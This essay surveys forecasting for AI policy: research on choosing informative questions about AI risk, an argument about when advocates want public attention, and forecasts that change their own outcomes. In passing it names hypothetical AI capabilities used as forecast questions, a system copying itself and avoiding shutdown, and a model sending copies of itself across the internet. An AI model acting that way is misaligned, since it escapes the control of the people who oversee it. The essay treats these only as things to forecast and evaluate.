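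Campaigners can change the probability of an outcome. If a month's work adds five points to a bill's chances, that gain matters more when they care about the bill. The same work achieves little where the result is already settled, so an outcome forecast helps them avoid bills that are almost certain to pass or fail. They also need an issue forecast for timing, because a draft has to be ready before a policy window opens.

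### Choosing the questions

Few forecasting questions are written to inform a particular decision. *Collaborative Intelligence* reports that tournaments run for US intelligence agencies favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, even when they were less relevant to policy. Several groups have tried to write questions that are more useful to decision-makers.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures how informative a question is by how much its answer is expected to change someone's belief about a larger question. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the larger question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. In April and May 2023 they brought together eleven people worried about this and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and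 argument. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find an AI system with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

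Rosenberg and colleagues also give an example of a question that is at least 5% as informative as knowing the final answer. A worried participant starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, the participant's forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Their expected Brier scores on the catastrophe question are:

Before learning whether the event happened: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188  
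After: 0.2 × (0.062 × 0.938) + 0.8 × (0.297 × 0.703) = 0.179

On this scale, the answer reduces the expected error by 4.7%. The participant thinks a change as large as 25% to 6.2% is unlikely.

The institute's measure concerns beliefs and the economist's concerns decisions, so the two can give different results. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such a disaster should lead to the same policy response. On that view, closing the whole gap would have no value for policy.

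Popularity was a poor guide to how informative a question was. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their view of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these against ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Regardless of resolution date, the best interview question would remove about 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

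The interview questions were more often about harm from AI and less often about the speed of progress than the platforms' questions were. The platforms' users had in effect set their own agenda, which left out much of what the experts thought important. But the ratings come from eight people, most of them sceptical about the risk, who spent no more than a minute on each question. Nobody can check before 2030 whether these raters will change their minds as they expect. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that the platforms weren't trying to find informative questions.

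The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started from policy scenarios instead. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) wrote three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether tensions between the United States and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed. They chose measurable signs of each scenario, such as trade and visa numbers, and asked about 1,000 registered forecasters on the site Foretell to predict them. They then measured how far the forecasts departed from past trends. For example, American trade with China in 2019 was $109 billion below the trend. Dividing that by $71 billion, the width of the range that past data made likely, gives a departure of 1.5, which they could compare with departures in visas or public opinion.

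The forecasts pointed to rising tensions but could not yet separate a boom from a decline in AI. Tensions did rise in 2025, while the industry also grew. Page and colleagues wanted the method to give early warning of which scenario was coming. Officials who disagree about that can still agree in advance what to do if the signs start to favour one scenario. Until then, they need policies that would work tolerably in all three scenarios.

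CSET later used Foretell to study the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, and divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve and those who didn't. The groups disagreed partly about what would happen, such as how much revenue the largest technology companies would earn. Nearly 400 outside forecasters could help settle those questions, and they sided with the pessimists more often. But the groups also disagreed about causes. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, while none of the pessimists did, and a forecast of the sector's strength can't settle that disagreement.

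Arb Research, a consultancy, wrote *AI safety forecasting questions* for Open Philanthropy and rated each question's importance from one to three stars. Many of the three-star questions are labelled impossible or too difficult to resolve, including one on how likely the first much larger model would be to send copies of itself across the internet. Arb proposed a "resolution council" to settle such questions by judgement. *Metaculus Launches Future of AI Series* announced that a selection of the questions was open to Metaculus users.

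The star ratings don't always match what a funder needs to know. Whether the EU will pass a regulation designed to slow AI got three stars, while how much $5 million of lobbying would raise the chance of that got two, although a funder deciding on a grant needs the second answer. One of the few questions about attention was whether a major English-language newspaper would run a front-page story on the economic impact of language models by 2029, which was so likely that the answer could hardly have changed anyone's plans.

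Some useful forecasting questions are hard to write. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts* describes an attempt to write one about whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, which was difficult because many of the commitments were vague. Anthropic, for instance, had promised security that would make theft of its models by certain attackers "unlikely" without saying how unlikely. The resulting question uses the interpretation of each commitment most favorable to the company, so only clear-cut failures would count.

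The wider record of adoption is discouraging. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, Foretell's successor, has closed after collecting 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us* mentions that Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. The article suggests one reason is that strategists ask "should we do X?" while forecasters answer "will Y happen?" *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* says that effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that they have little to show for it.

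### Whether to want the attention

Some advocates forecast that the public will care more about AI, assume that better policy will follow, and so try to draw that attention sooner. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that this is a mistake.

Leicht argues that the effects of AI are hard to see, because its benefits are spread thinly through the economy and some of the worst risks may give no clear warning. When AI becomes prominent, people will therefore attach it to grievances they already have, about jobs, large technology companies or President Trump. How hostile they become will depend on how well politicians can link AI to those grievances and on how bad the public mood is, and AI policy specialists can't predict or control either. Leicht considers it a robust prediction that AI will be unpopular and that pressure for regulation will grow, but he doesn't think anyone can say how strong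 the pressure will be or what laws it will produce.

He therefore wants advocates to keep quiet about subjects that need precise rules, such as the safety of frontier models, and to settle them before the public is paying attention. For subjects that will become prominent anyway, such as job losses, he recommends preparing policies that politicians will find attractive once the public is paying attention, which takes little effort if done early. He accepts that public attention helps people block policies. A coalition that ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction defeated the federal freeze on state AI laws, and its members only had to agree that they opposed it.

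The data centre elections support part of this. Much of the anger was about electricity prices, and nearly every candidate ended up against data centres. California fits too, since its governor vetoed the much-discussed SB 1047 and signed a narrower bill a year later.

The best reply is that low public attention doesn't make good rules more likely than no rules. The AI Act's draft of November 2021, written when hardly anyone outside Brussels was following it, exempted the makers of general-purpose AI. Binding duties, which were fairly precise, came only after ChatGPT had made the subject famous. Leicht could answer that the Act's computing threshold is the kind of rule that ties the law to the technology of the moment. That may be a flaw, but it is hard to see why a supporter of regulation should have preferred the 2021 draft.

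Leicht anticipates this objection. He thinks companies should compromise now because rules written later by populists would be much worse for them. He also defends the delay as democratic, because it gives elected representatives time to produce something voters can judge. But his bargain depends on companies believing that public attention is coming. A credible issue forecast would give them a reason to negotiate before the issue becomes prominent. If they negotiated well, the public might never become as angry as forecast.

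### Forecasts that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that makes itself come true a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his 1948 example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. A self-defeating forecast leads people who believe it to prevent what it predicts.

The study of the worried and the sceptical contains a mild example of a self-defeating forecast. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe, and three of them said one reason was that policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. If they were right, people who had loudly forecast disaster had made it less likely, and their forecasts would look less accurate as a result.

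Some forecasts of this kind have no correct answer because publishing them can change the outcome. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody acts and a 20% chance if a regulator steps in, and the regulator steps in whenever the published forecast is above 25%. Any forecast above 25% then lowers the real chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no single number is correct. Publishing 60% cuts the risk by two-thirds, but its expected Brier score is 0.32, worse than always answering 50%. The forecaster can publish both figures, one for each choice the regulator could make, but only the figure for the choice actually made can be tested.

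A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one correct answer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027, and the institute's chief executive says this prediction informs much of Anthropic's work. A company that plans for such systems will buy chips and hire researchers to build them, which makes the systems more likely to arrive on time. If every leading company expected them in 2040, they might well arrive later. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

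Announcements about rivals can ease or intensify competition. *Information Hazards in AI Races* models competitors who each trade off safety against speed. In this model, companies that learn they are far apart may compete less, which makes a disaster less likely, while those that learn they are close may compete harder.

Issue forecasts are probably more likely to be self-fulfilling, much as the false download counts were in the music experiment, while forecasts of harm are more likely to be self-defeating. A forecaster can limit both effects by showing the forecast only to the person making the decision, but then nobody else can check it. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has informed decisions at frontier AI companies and in the US government but can't publish most of the details.
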